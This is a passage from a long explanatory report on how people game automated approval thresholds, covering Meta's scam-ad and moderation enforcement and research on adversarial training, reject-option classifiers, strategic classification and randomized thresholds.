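The gaming of known cutoffs is also better documented than attacks designed to fool a learned fraud model. Researchers have measured the gaming of cutoffs in records of millions of people and hundreds of thousands of loan applications, and in lending they could link it to later defaults. Most of the evidence on attacks against fraud models comes from simulations by researchers, who also ran the test on a live system. These studies show that such attacks can work, but not how often criminals use them.

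## Threshold gaming in content moderation and advertising

Most social media posts appear immediately and stay up unless the platform finds a reason to remove them, whereas a loan application has no effect until a lender approves it. Platforms typically use two cutoffs, as payment systems do, but set both low. They automatically remove posts with the lowest approval scores, send slightly higher-scoring posts to a reviewer or show them to fewer people, and leave the rest up.

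Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes an early version of this arrangement. One model predicted whether a post was, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decided whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. In November 2024, Meta said it ranked posts in the review queue by how severe the possible harm was, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules. A minor violation that spread slowly could therefore wait a long time for review.

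Platforms publish content by default partly because of its volume. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the total were 200 billion, checking 1% of the pieces for 30 seconds each would occupy about 33,000 full-time reviewers.

Leaving posts up by default makes the attacker's job easier. A fraudster may need an approval score above 95% to get a loan without review, but a scammer on a social network only has to avoid a score low enough for the platform to act. Review delays a borrower's money, but a post that stays visible while it waits for a reviewer keeps gaining an audience, so flooding the review queue can protect harmful posts.

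### Meta's 95% bar for banning advertisers

According to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising, but they had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Staff called these higher prices "penalty bids".

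A 95% certainty of fraud is an approval score of 5%. An advertiser that Meta's systems considered 90% likely to be a fraud could therefore stay on the platform. If the only choices were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, the cheapest rule would be:

ban if p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_wrong

where p is the probability of fraud, C_miss is the cost of leaving a scammer active and C_wrong is the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A bar of 95% makes sense under this rule if a wrongful ban costs 19 times as much as a missed scammer. A company that counts its own lost revenue but not its users' losses could easily reach such a ratio.

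According to other documents, Meta also banned advertisers for repeated violations. It would block small advertisers only after flagging them at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

Reuters also reported Meta's internal estimates. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. The 15 billion figure counts views, so it can't be compared directly with the 159 million scam ads that Meta (2026) says it removed in 2025.

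Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but did not provide a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

Another dispute concerns how much revenue Meta would give up to stop scams. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. That is about 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

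### What the penalty price does

Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after its introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Based on the internal estimates, it might not deter the most profitable scams. Annual revenue of $7 billion from 15 billion showings a day is about $1.28 per thousand showings. At that price, a scam that takes $1,000 from each victim covers its advertising costs with one victim in every 780,000 showings. If the penalty doubled the price, the scam would need one in every 390,000. An honest shop with thin margins, if wrongly suspected of fraud, might have to stop advertising long before such a scammer did.

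Advertisers could also learn something about the hidden score from the penalty. An advertiser with two accounts could run the same ad from both and compare the prices. Auction prices vary for many other reasons, so the comparison would be noisy, and the reporting does not describe anyone using this method.

The documents show that Meta tolerated advertisers it considered likely scammers, but they do not by themselves show that advertisers adjusted their behavior to stay below 95%. Proof would require records of an advertiser's score before and after each change, like the repeated trials the European bank saved for its loan applications.

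Some advertisers may have had little need to adjust. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, a Chinese company among its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

### Lawsuits and the European investigation

Lawsuits against Meta have challenged the penalty price. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026, alleging that Meta's systems flag likely scams and that the company then charges a premium to run them (BLB&G, *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to bring such a case, and its complaint also challenges the higher prices (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Meta called Rhode Island's suit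 "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

Meta won a separate case brought by investors. The judge ruled that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam ads had received billions of views in the EU. The Commission faults Meta for failing to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post such ads in large numbers, often automatically. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Meta "firmly"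 rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

### How advertisers and users adapt

Better evidence of deliberate evasion comes from a study Meta commissioned in 2024 from Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned ads. One of the consultants posed as a customer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Propellerfish found firms selling tools that hid advertisers' identities and made fraudulent ads look harmless. It also found "ad optimization specialists" who exploited weaknesses in Meta's enforcement, and people using AI to generate fake documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. The published account gives no success rates for these methods.

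Advertisers could also avoid removal by using a better-protected account. Meta sold most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies. When its systems flagged an ad from one of these agencies, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. According to an internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. One agency promised on its website an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with other agents.

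In May 2025, Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million worth of banned ads in a month. More than 75% of that spending came from protected accounts. Most Chinese advertising went through the agencies anyway, so this doesn't prove that the protection attracted scammers. Meta said the figures were not final.

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system in November 2025 with ads offering users a 10% weekly return on their money. He told three smaller agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules, and all three accepted him for a fee of $30 or less and a share of his ad spending. His ads began running within 20 minutes, reached more than 20,000 users in a week and brought in more than three dozen inquiries. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had quickly shut down flagged ads. The test with agencies was small, and Horwitz could not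 see any scores, so it is unclear whether the ads passed the automated checks or the systems flagged them but left them up for human review.

Many scammers can also return after a ban. The Rhode Island complaint alleges that a banned advertiser needs only a new email address or phone number to do so. A 2022 Meta analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, though Stone told Reuters that Meta disables some of these accounts on the day they are created. Checking advertisers' identities makes new accounts more expensive. These checks cut scam ads by up to 29% in Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, but Meta's delivery system then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. Meta plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March.

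Large numbers of similar ads are harder to interpret. Stanciuc reports that one ad in the Rhode Island case, which promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days, ran in more than 2,000 versions. A scammer might produce that many to find the ones that pass, but honest advertisers also test many versions to see which get the most clicks. Meta's software offered Horwitz ten AI-generated variants of his own ad.

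Users who adapt their wording create a similar problem for models trained on older posts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) mentions regional code words, changing slang, emoji with special meanings and coded language for drug sales, but doesn't measure how many people use them to avoid removal. The most rigorous evidence of adaptation on a platform is still the Instagram experiment by DeKoven and colleagues, in which automated services quickly reduced their activity to below a hidden limit and then probed it. However, that limit applied to each account's daily actions, not to a model's score.

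### Borderline content

Platforms use the term "borderline content" for posts that come close to breaking a rule but don't. These posts don't necessarily get borderline scores from a moderation model. A carefully worded scam that breaks no written rule may correctly get a very low violation score, while a clear violation written in an unfamiliar dialect may get a borderline one.

Police in Singapore gave Meta a list of 146 scams in late 2024. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% of them broke its policies. The other 77% "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a presentation seen by Reuters. These scams included offers of 80% off a designer brand, ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to represent major technology companies.

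A perfect model of Meta's written policies would have approved all of those ads, so moving the threshold or retraining the model on the same policies would not have helped. An advertiser who stays within the letter of the rules doesn't need to find the threshold. To block such ads, the company has to change the rule or give reviewers more discretion, and more discretion makes decisions less predictable for honest advertisers.

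Instead of removing a post or leaving it alone, a platform can demote it, which means showing it to fewer people. If the platform gradually reduces a post's audience as the post gets closer to breaking the rules, its author gains little by stopping just short of a violation. The author could still gain if borderline posts attract so much attention that they spread widely despite the demotion.

Small edits make even a clear rule difficult to enforce. Meta gave the example of a misleading image about public health, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near copy in which two small wording changes made the headline true. A system that treats all three as the same will remove the accurate version, while one that tolerates too few differences will miss the screenshot.

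### Raising the bar for removal

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less severe violations, it would wait for someone to report the post.

Suppose a platform removes posts that are at least 80% likely to break its rules, then raises the threshold to 95%. It has 10,000 posts above 95%, and 98% of them actually break the rules. Another 10,000 are between 80% and 95%, and 88% of those break the rules.

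| | Bar at 80% | Bar at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts removed | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,400 | 200 |
| Precision | 93% | 98% |
| Additional violations left up | 0 | 8,800 |

The change spares 1,200 legitimate posts and leaves up 8,800 violations, or about seven for each legitimate post spared. It also makes evasion easier. Someone whose post is rated 99% likely to break the rules has to lower its log-odds by 3.2 to get below 80%, but by only 1.7 to get below 95%.

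According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, turned off some that made too many mistakes and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half between late 2024 and the end of March 2025. By the next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), they had fallen by more than 75%.

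Part of that improvement may have come simply from removing less:

wrongful removals = total removals × (1 − precision)

Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta halved its automatic removals of harmful content. If the share of removals that were mistaken stayed the same, that alone would halve the number of mistakes, although the figures may not cover the same countries and months. Social Media Today makes the same objection.

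Meta estimated from samples that most kinds of violating content remained about as common as before. The exceptions were violent content, and bullying and harassment, which both increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A platform-wide average can also hide a large change for a few people. Ynetnews describes a count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers, in which hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. The count had no comparison group, and a change of government in the same month as the new policy may have contributed to the hostility.

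Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so roughly one in eleven of Facebook's enforcement actions was wrong. In 2025, Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are compatible because the second divides mistakes by all content posted rather than by enforcement actions. With 200 billion posts a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. Neither figure counts the violations that Meta missed.

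A better model can reduce both kinds of error without changing the threshold. In Meta's early tests, newer AI systems found over twice as much sexual solicitation as its human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

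## Classifiers trained to reject manipulated inputs

Most of the models in the studies above had learned only from ordinary examples. Adversarial training adds manipulated ones. For each training image, the developer searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed image. The aim is to find the model f that minimizes

the average over (x, y) of: max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

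Tramèr calls this the only experimentally tested defense to have lasted (*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, 2021). But the best models of the time still labeled only about two-thirds of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, 2021).

An approval gate only has to score a disguised bad item low enough that a person reviews it, even if it doesn't classify the item as bad. Several research teams have therefore trained classifiers to abstain on manipulated inputs.

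### A fixed price for rejection

In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) trained a classifier and a separate rejection function together. As in Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and a fixed c between 0 and 1/2 for a rejection.

Training minimizes the average loss after the worst allowed change to each input, so the simulated attacker can try to change either the predicted label or the decision to reject. If c, the penalty for rejecting an input, were 0, the model could reject everything without any loss. With two classes, guessing would do at least as well as rejecting if c were 1/2 or more.

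Kato and colleagues tested ATRO with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. One task was to tell airplanes from other objects in CIFAR-10. The model was trained on changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel (out of 255) and tested on changes of up to 8. Its error was 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a model that had a reject option but no adversarial training. Both rejected about 4% of the images, so the gain came mostly from more accurate classification. The 16.7% error is less impressive if one test image in ten showed an airplane, as in the full collection, because a program that always answered "not an airplane" would then be wrong only 10% of the time under any attack.

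Another experiment tested simpler models on a set of Australian credit applications, with c at 0.2. When an attacker could change each field by up to 0.01 on the data's numerical scale, a model with an ordinary reject option rejected nothing and its error rose to 49%. ATRO still rejected 15% of the applications and kept its error at 13%. When the limit was 0.1, both models rejected nothing and mislabeled 55% of the applications. A large enough change moves an application across the entire region where the model abstains.

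Pang and colleagues later tested ATRO on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Only 36% of the attacked images it accepted got the right label, while a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained model reached 57%.

### Confidence that falls as changes grow

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* presents a method, CCAT, that trains a model to lose confidence as the change to an image grows. With K classes, the target probability for the correct class is

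target = λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − r/ε)^ρ

Here r is the largest change to any pixel, ε is the largest change allowed in training, and ρ was 10 in the experiments. With ten classes, the target confidence is 100% for an unchanged image, 41% for a change a tenth of the maximum size, and 10%, the same as random guessing, for a change of the maximum size. An ordinary threshold then rejects inputs with low confidence. The hope is that a model trained to give low confidence for the largest allowed changes will also do so for changes larger than any in training.

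The test combined seven types of attack, most of which maximized confidence in a wrong label, as MaxConfidence does. The table gives the number of images that could pass the threshold and the share for which at least one attack produced a wrong label that passed.

| Images and type of change | Standard adversarial training | CCAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers, same changes as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% |
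| House numbers, changes twice as large | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| House numbers, limit on total change instead | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, same changes as in training | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, changes twice as large | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change instead | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT did much better than standard adversarial training against an unfamiliar type of change, but almost no better against larger changes on CIFAR-10. With the threshold in place, its error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was also lower, at 6.7% compared with 15.5%.

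More thorough testing found many more failures. On the house numbers, the best single attack run broke through on 23.6% of the images, and all 84 runs together broke through on 39.1%. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested CCAT on house numbers with stronger attacks and changes about twice as large as in training. CCAT failed on 94.5% of the images, compared with 53.1% in the earlier test. The two measures differ slightly, but Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results mainly to their stronger attacks.

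### Estimating confidence in the correct label

Pang and colleagues compare a model's confidence in the label it chose with its "true confidence", the probability it gives to the correct label. The two are equal when the model is right. When the model is wrong and more than 50% confident, its true confidence must be below 50%, because the probabilities add up to 100%. Anyone who knew both numbers could spot every such mistake. In one test on attacked images, rejecting by true confidence instead of ordinary confidence raised accuracy among the accepted images from 57% to 89%.

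Calculating true confidence requires the correct label, which nobody has at the time of the decision. Pang and colleagues therefore trained a second output, A(x), to estimate the ratio of true confidence to ordinary confidence:

rectified confidence = confidence × A(x)

They proved that this works under two conditions. If A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, and confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), then rectified confidence is above 50% for every right label and below 50% for every wrong one. At a confidence of 95%, A(x) can be off by as much as 0.47. But at such high confidence the ideal A(x) is close to 1 for a right label and close to 0 for a wrong one, so the condition comes close to assuming that A(x) already separates right labels from wrong ones. Only about half of the attacked images in their test met the conditions, and an operator cannot tell which ones do without knowing the true labels.

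The practical gain was small. With a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct predictions, accuracy under attacks aimed only at the label was 58.2%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary confidence. Pang and colleagues also designed attacks against both the label and the rejection rule, and these needed changes about 2.6 times as large. The ratio was nearly the same for an older rejection method.

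### The cost of rejecting harmless changes

Many of these tests count any rejection of an altered image as a success. A model could therefore score well by accepting unaltered images and rejecting everything else. An approval gate that did this would be safe but useless, because it would also reject submissions from honest people who had compressed a photograph or rounded a figure.

Chen and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images and withstood changes of up to 0.4 on 75.5% of images. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one version that differed by 0.02 or less. The training target helps explain this. With the original paper's settings for digits, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target confidence to about 55%.

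They therefore gave each rejection a price that depends on the size of the change r, where ε is the attacker's maximum:

- Step price: 1 if r is at most α·ε, and 0 for larger changes. The operator chooses α.
- Ramp price: (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls gradually from 1 to 0. A higher t makes it fall faster.

The loss for each image is the largest that the attacker can cause with any allowed change. If the model accepts the changed image and misclassifies it, the loss is 1. If the model rejects the image, the loss is the value assigned to that rejection.

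Chen and colleagues' defense accepts an image only if nearby versions get the same label. On CIFAR-10, they used a ten-step search to look for a version with a different label within 1.4 brightness steps per pixel. They chose that distance so that the check rejected about 5% of the unaltered images that the model had labeled correctly.

Suppose that every ordinary image lies 3 units from the boundary between two labels, and that an attacker can move it 4 units. Without a reject option, the attacker can push the image across the boundary. If the model rejects everything within 1 unit of the boundary, the attacker can push the image only 1 unit past it, so the image is still rejected. The model also accepts and correctly labels any image that has moved less than 2 units, so small changes don't cause rejections.

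The test included two kinds of attack designed for this defense. One looked for small changes that would cause a rejection. The other looked for an image that would get the same wrong label with high confidence both before and after the search for a nearby version. The average losses on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Rejecting altered images is free | Rejecting small changes costs 1 | Same price, attacks twice as large |
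| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.887 |
| Consistency check | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

"Small" here means up to 5% of the attacker's maximum change. The consistency check did best, but it still failed on 43% of the images, and on 78% when the attacker could make changes twice as large. Rectified confidence did no better than a plain threshold.

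The 5% rejection rate also matters when nobody attacks. In the earlier example of a gate that approves 90,000 items a day, rejecting 5% of the good ones would add about 4,500 reviews to the usual 10,000. Reviewers who can handle 11,000 would fall behind. Rejecting 1% would add about 900, which they could just manage.

A consistency check on a form may do no more than raise the approval threshold. In the earlier lending model, every $1,000 of stated income adds 0.1 to the log-odds of approval. Approving only applications that would still pass with $10,000 less income is the same as raising the threshold from 95% to 98.1%. An applicant who had to overstate income by $43,300 would now have to overstate it by $53,300.

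### How much a reject option can add

The protection from a rejected band is also limited. Without a band, an image 3 units from the boundary is safe from changes of less than 3 units. A wider band protects it from larger changes, but a band extending 3 units on each side of the boundary would reject the unaltered image. The protection can therefore never reach 6 units, twice the original distance.

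Tramèr proved a general version of this limit. Suppose that a detector labels an ordinary input correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Give the input to the detector, and use its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search for an input within ε/2 that it accepts, and use that label instead.

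The original input is within ε/2 of the altered one, so the search always has an accepted input to find. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, where every accepted label is correct. Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 yields a detector that withstands changes of ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

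The search in step 2 is far too slow for neural networks, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast, reliable detector being built before an equally reliable fast classifier. Tramèr doubts this will happen, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

The proof also relies on distance being the same in both directions, but changing an answer on a form is often riskier in one direction than the other. An applicant takes a risk by overstating income but none by understating it, so the factor of two may not carry over to lending.

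Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved a trade-off that holds wherever a two-class model abstains. If the boundary between the labels stays fixed and the model abstains on a larger region, its error on manipulated inputs falls and its error on ordinary inputs rises. The error on ordinary inputs includes abstentions, so it can rise without the model mislabeling more of them. Resisting attacks by abstaining therefore gives up some correct automatic decisions. How many depends on the number of good items in the added region, which the theorem doesn't determine. An operator can also improve the model, which the theorem holds fixed.

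### Claims that adaptive attacks overturned

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a slow classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. One detector's claims implied 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best known classifier reached 30%. Another team reported success on handwritten digits against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace one digit with another.

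By contrast, results backed by mathematical proof almost exactly matched the predicted factor of two. The best provable classifier withstood changes of 4 brightness steps on 39% of CIFAR-10 images, and a provable detector withstood changes of 8 steps on 37%.

Tramèr's main explanation for the implausible claims is that most of the teams had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Researchers already had a warning from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which reports bypassing ten detection methods. Many of these failed even against an attacker who did not know which defense was in use. The features that designers had thought typical of manipulated images turned out not to be.

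Later defenses had similar problems. In the tests of CCAT, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality let through mistakes on 91% of the house-number images, even though the attacks did not target the detector. Pang and colleagues found that CCAT's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images fell from 52% under a standard attack to 34% under one that tried each wrong label in turn.

A fair test therefore has to attack the label and the rejection rule together, from many starting points, and keep the worst result for each item. An approval gate makes this somewhat simpler because only one outcome benefits the attacker. The tester can take known bad items and look for changes that raise their approval scores while getting them past any second check.

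### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

The defenses above assume that an attacker makes a limited change to a genuine input. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any input at all. Their algorithm, Rejectron, examines a batch of new, unlabeled items before it decides which ones to reject:

1. Train a classifier on past items with known labels.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with the classifier on every past item but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
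3. Reject the items on which they disagree, and repeat until no such rule remains.

The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If the classifier were still wrong about many new items, the true rule would agree with it on the past items and disagree with it on those new ones, so the algorithm would not have stopped. This is how the algorithm catches an attacker who repeats one successful item many times.

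With probability at least 1 − δ, two shares both stay below ε*: the share of the batch that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and the share of unaltered items that it rejects. The formula is

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

where n is the number of past items and also the number of new ones. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the available rules are. It is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible combination, and it equals 10 for linear rules with nine features.

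Even for such simple rules, with 100,000 past items and 100,000 new ones, the bound guarantees only that each share is below about 6%. A guarantee of 1% takes about 4.6 million of each, and 0.1% takes about 600 million. When future items came from the same population as past ones, certifying an error rate of 0.1% took about 6,900 error-free approvals. A better algorithm could not entirely avoid the need for so much data, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the required number of items grows with 1/ε² in the worst case.

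Approval systems also violate some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires one fixed rule that determines the true label from the input alone. A borrower who hid a debt can submit the same form as one who paid it off, so no such rule exists for that form. If the best available rule is wrong about a share η of items, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is roughly 3% when η is 0.1%.

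Waiting for a batch is also a problem for a system that approves items immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check daily on images that are already online and blocking them later if necessary. Like delayed enforcement, this works better for posts than for payments.

### Items that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) removes the need for a batch. Items arrive one by one, and each is either a natural item from a fixed population or one inserted by an adversary. The model predicts or abstains, and then learns the true label. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, explains that in this theory a wrong prediction on any item counts as an error, as does abstaining on a natural item, but abstaining on an inserted item does not.

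The algorithm keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and measures how much these rules could still disagree about natural items. It abstains if both possible labels would each leave at least 60% of that disagreement. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more. If the prediction is wrong, the true label removes more than 40% of the disagreement, so the algorithm cannot make many mistakes before it learns the rule.

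This setting resembles an approval gate more closely than the batch model does. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) points out that the learner has no clean training set, since earlier items may include the adversary's. But the original algorithm has to know the population of natural items to measure disagreement. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) address the case where the population is unknown. The latter's most general result for that case assumes that the adversary chooses the inserted items in advance, whereas people who probe an approval threshold choose each attempt after seeing the last result. For such adaptive adversaries, that paper's results require either a known population or rules with a special structure.

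When a model isn't penalized for abstaining on inserted items, its score also leaves out the harm from flooding a review queue. An attacker could insert thousands of doubtful items a day without adding to the model's error count.

Most of the theory, including Goldwasser and colleagues', requires the true label to follow a fixed rule. Heinzler allows random errors in the labels, but only for rules that compare a single number with a cutoff. Applicants choose which debts to hide, so hidden debts are not random errors.

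An approval gate also differs in when it receives labels. In the basic model, the algorithm sees the true label after every decision, and *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* extends the theory to labels that stay hidden after an abstention. At an approval gate, reviewers supply a label when the classifier abstains, but the label of an approved item may arrive late or never, so the gate cannot learn from its mistakes as the algorithm does.

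## Moving and randomizing the threshold

An operator who learns about a gate's mistakes too late can still plan for them. If the operator knows roughly how much people value approval and how hard it is for them to raise their scores, the operator can predict who will raise their scores and choose a threshold that still separates good items from bad ones afterward.

This is the idea behind strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game with a fixed order of moves:

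1. The operator publishes a rule.
2. Each person sees the rule and changes their input if approval is worth more to them than the change costs.
3. The operator scores a success for each person whom the rule classifies correctly, judged by their original input.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts counting books in admissions, parents can fill an attic with unread ones. Hardt and colleagues assume the rule is public because they consider secrecy unreliable.

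They proved that an operator can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as the cost of buying books does, but that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers had misjudged the costs.

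### Raising a fixed threshold

When approval depends on a single score, planning for gaming usually means raising the threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. Approval is worth 1, and each extra point costs a third. With a threshold of 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 would raise their scores and pass. With a threshold of 52, someone at 49 would have to pay 1, the full value of approval, so moving up is no longer worthwhile, but it still is for people at 50 and 51. Every decision is now correct, but the qualified people at 50 and 51 have to pay to be approved.

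Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over qualified people, of the least that each would have to spend to pass:

social burden = E[minimum cost of passing | qualified]

They proved that any threshold more accurate than one that ignores gaming also increases the social burden. The proof assumes that raising one's true chance of being qualified always costs something and lowering it is free. The operator can choose any threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one. Moving past the most accurate threshold adds to the burden without making decisions more accurate.

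The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and Milli and colleagues found that this gap widens as the operator becomes more accurate. They illustrate this with data on FICO scores, the most common US credit scores. Honest people who lack the means to raise their scores, or who refuse to exaggerate, fall below the higher threshold. At an approval gate, they have to wait for review, while people who game the score are approved automatically.

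### Drawing the threshold at random

A random threshold can discourage gaming while still giving applicants below a high cutoff a chance of approval. Suppose that an applicant gains 1 from approval and loses 3 for each unit they add to their score, and that a fraudulent application starts with a score of 0.6. The operator announces how it will choose the threshold, but the applicant has to submit before the draw.

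| Threshold | Score that always passes | Cost of reaching it | Worth gaming? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Drawn evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Barely |
| Drawn evenly from 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | No |

A smaller change doesn't help in the last case either, because every 0.1 added to the score costs 0.3 but raises the chance of approval by only 25 percentage points.

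The random threshold rejects some honest applications that the fixed threshold of 0.8 always approved. One that scores 0.85 now passes only 62.5% of the time. The operator could instead deter the same fraudster with a fixed threshold of 0.94. The application at 0.85 would then fail unless the applicant spent 0.27 to raise its score, while one at 0.97 would always pass, compared with 92.5% of the time under the random threshold. A fraudster who starts at 0.7 would also prefer the fixed threshold of 0.94, because spending 0.72 would guarantee approval. Under the random threshold, that fraudster has no reason to raise the score and passes 25% of the time.

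To remove the incentive at every starting score, the range of possible thresholds has to satisfy

width of the range ≥ value of approval / cost per unit of score

In the example, the threshold's range must be at least a third wide. If approval were worth 3, the range would have to cover the entire scale from 0 to 1, and an application scoring 0.9 would fail one time in ten. If approval were worth more than that, randomness alone could not remove the incentive. A random threshold therefore works better against small frauds than large ones, unless raising the score costs more as the amount at stake grows.

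In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný apply the same idea to attackers who choose how aggressive to be. In their example, an attacker guesses passwords on a server, and the defender investigates any address that makes too many login attempts per second. If the limit is fixed at 10, the attacker can safely make 10 attempts per second. If the defender picks the limit uniformly at random between 0 and 20, the attacker's best rate is still 10 attempts per second, but it now goes undetected only half the time. The expected number of undetected guesses falls from 10 to 5 per second, although low limits also cause more false alarms.

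Lisý and colleagues found that choosing randomly among many thresholds substantially lowered the defender's expected cost, including the cost of false alarms. They also proved that the best strategy sometimes requires infinitely many thresholds, but about 120 come within 5% of the optimum when the cost curves have simple shapes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reports that, at equilibrium, a defender needs to randomize only among thresholds on the attacker's reward. In fraud control, such a threshold might apply to the amount the attacker would gain from a suspicious payment.

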